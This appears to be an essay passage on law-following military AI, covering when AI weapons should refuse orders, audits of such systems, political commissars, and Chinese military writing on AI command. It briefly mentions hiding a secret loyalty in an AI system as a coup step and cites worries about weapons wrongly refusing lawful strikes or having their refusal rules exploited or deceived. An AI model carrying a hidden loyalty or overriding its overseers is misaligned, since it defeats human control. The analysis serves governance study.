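Even a correct reading of the law may not protect the public. A machine trained to follow the law as Xu's court-martial applied it would probably have obeyed the order to enter Beijing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that some steps towards a coup, such as hiding a secret loyalty in an AI system, may not be illegal, so developers would have to forbid them separately.

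### Refusal in battle

Refusal can also cost lives. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn that an autonomous weapon might wrongly refuse to attack a lawful target and so endanger the soldiers who depend on it. The law of war leaves much to judgement, including whether a civilian has joined the fighting closely enough to become a lawful target. At the workshop, which brought more than forty scholars to Cambridge in August 2025, participants also asked whether a machine should follow the wording of a law or its purpose, and whether people would accept machines that enforce every rule perfectly.

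Refusal also conflicts with governments' defense of military AI, which is that humans stay in control. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article "I'm afraid I can't do that" describes a drone out of contact behind enemy lines that detects women and children near its target. To spare them, the drone must call off the attack without a human decision.

An enemy could exploit a machine that refuses to strike too close to civilians. He might park a rocket launcher beside a clinic, as he might against human pilots. With a machine, he could also move the launcher a little further from the clinic each night until the drones attacked. If every drone in the army ran the same model, he would learn how close to civilians all of them would strike.

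Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, consider refusing orders that are manifestly unlawful, that break the law of war, or that merely seem unethical. A machine that refused only manifestly unlawful orders would give an enemy the fewest refusals to exploit, but it would still have refused to kill the president's rival.

The rules could also differ at home and abroad. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar tentatively suggest banning AI weapons from firing at a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising. An enemy abroad would gain little from such a rule. But the weapons could still fire on foreign invaders at home, so a plotter would try to make them identify a crowd outside parliament as an invading force. The German plotters of July 1944 deceived their own army in a similar way.

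### Secrecy and the choice of readers

Somebody outside the ruler's control has to see the results of an audit. The evaluators whom AI companies let in during 2026 do not inspect armies. The coup report recommends publishing everything except facts that would help an enemy or a criminal. It proposes sharing those facts with officials, legislators from all the major parties, independent auditors and government AI safety institutes. The auditors would see enough to check that any redactions were justified.

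Militaries could object that each extra reader might leak how the weapons work. That is a good reason to keep a drone's weaknesses from most legislators, but they can learn whether it obeys illegal orders without learning how to jam it. The paper also recommends that legislatures have their own technical experts.

Several readers provide little protection if they all answer to the same office, as North Korea's three reporting chains do. A legislature controlled by the president's party can fail in the same way, which is why the authors insist on including the opposition.

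### Commissars in a democracy

In a 2026 Marine Corps University Press article on whether Western militaries should have commissars, Major Yuhan Lim argues that a political officer could connect battles with political aims. He cites the common view that American forces in Vietnam and the Middle East won battles without achieving their political goals. Lim thinks commanders lack the training to explain a war's purpose well to their troops, and that a commissar could do it. He would start at brigade level, since a company taking a hill needs little political advice, and would not let commissars punish soldiers for their opinions. He suggests that armies could first try the idea in exercises or give more influence to their existing foreign policy advisers.

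His argument depends on the claim that a military must follow the party in power anyway, so an officer who keeps it to that party's guidance would help. He overlooks the difference between obeying an elected government and serving its party. A commissar in a one-party state can expect the same party to stay in power for his whole career. In a democracy, a new government would have to either replace the commissars, making them party appointees, or trust those its opponents had chosen.

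A commentary from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, calls Soviet and Chinese commissars "enforcers" and argues that their existence shows the leaders lacked confidence in their commanders. The writer sees hints of the same "commissar mentality" in a Pentagon plan to attach teams to American forces to assess harm to civilians, and thinks the plan implies that officers cannot do a basic part of their job.

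Checking implies some distrust, which can harm morale, but the same objection would apply to military lawyers and financial auditors. The objection also fails to distinguish an overseer who protects civilians from one who protects a party. The standard an overseer applies matters more than his title. A commissar who measures loyalty to the president's programme can use his findings to help the president against his opponents, which would be hard for a team that measures civilian deaths.

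### Chinese military writing on AI and command

Although the Chinese army has political commissars, its writers on AI usually defend the role of the human commander rather than argue that machines must obey the party. Jaehwan Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles that PLA Daily published between January 2018 and June 2026. Articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025, and the number of these stating that a human commander keeps the final decision or the responsibility for it rose from 45 to 153. Their share of the AI articles rose only from about 5 to 6 per cent, so most of the increase came from the growth in AI coverage.

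PLA Daily's writers argue that only a human commander can bear responsibility for war. References to the battlefield and the chain of command outnumber references to party control by well over 20 to one. Jaehwan Lim warns against making too much of this ratio. He counted phrases instead of interpreting each article, and the newspaper prints what the Central Military Commission allows, so it cannot show what officers privately think. Defending the commander's authority can also be a political act, because it protects officers from interference by the party as well as by machines.

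Closely reading the minority of articles that refer to party control, rather than only counting them, could show whether their writers want machines to obey the party as a body, the chairman personally or the commander on the spot. The party can claim authority over AI without mentioning it, because "the Party commands the gun", the principle it adopted at Gutian in 1929, could cover drones as well as rifles. Under the chairman responsibility system, Xi Jinping has final authority. A rule that a human must decide would therefore not stop him from using drones against the public unless the officers between him and the drones could refuse.

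Xi may want AI to make up for officers he does not trust. Jaehwan Lim writes that Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul reached a similar conclusion in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026, after studying thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. Lim finds almost no support in PLA Daily for replacing commanders with AI. He also sees a practical obstacle, because officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and software that learns from their reports will repeat the exaggeration.

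PLA Daily has published about 340 articles linking AI to data quality, and it has also covered falsified reports. Jaehwan Lim found no article in the newspaper that connects the purges with the data military AI would use. The newspaper's writers may not see the connection, or they may be unable to print it. AI systems that rely on cameras and other sensors would be less affected, because readiness reports are not among their main inputs. Xi's purges may therefore damage his knowledge of his own army more than the army's ability to find targets.
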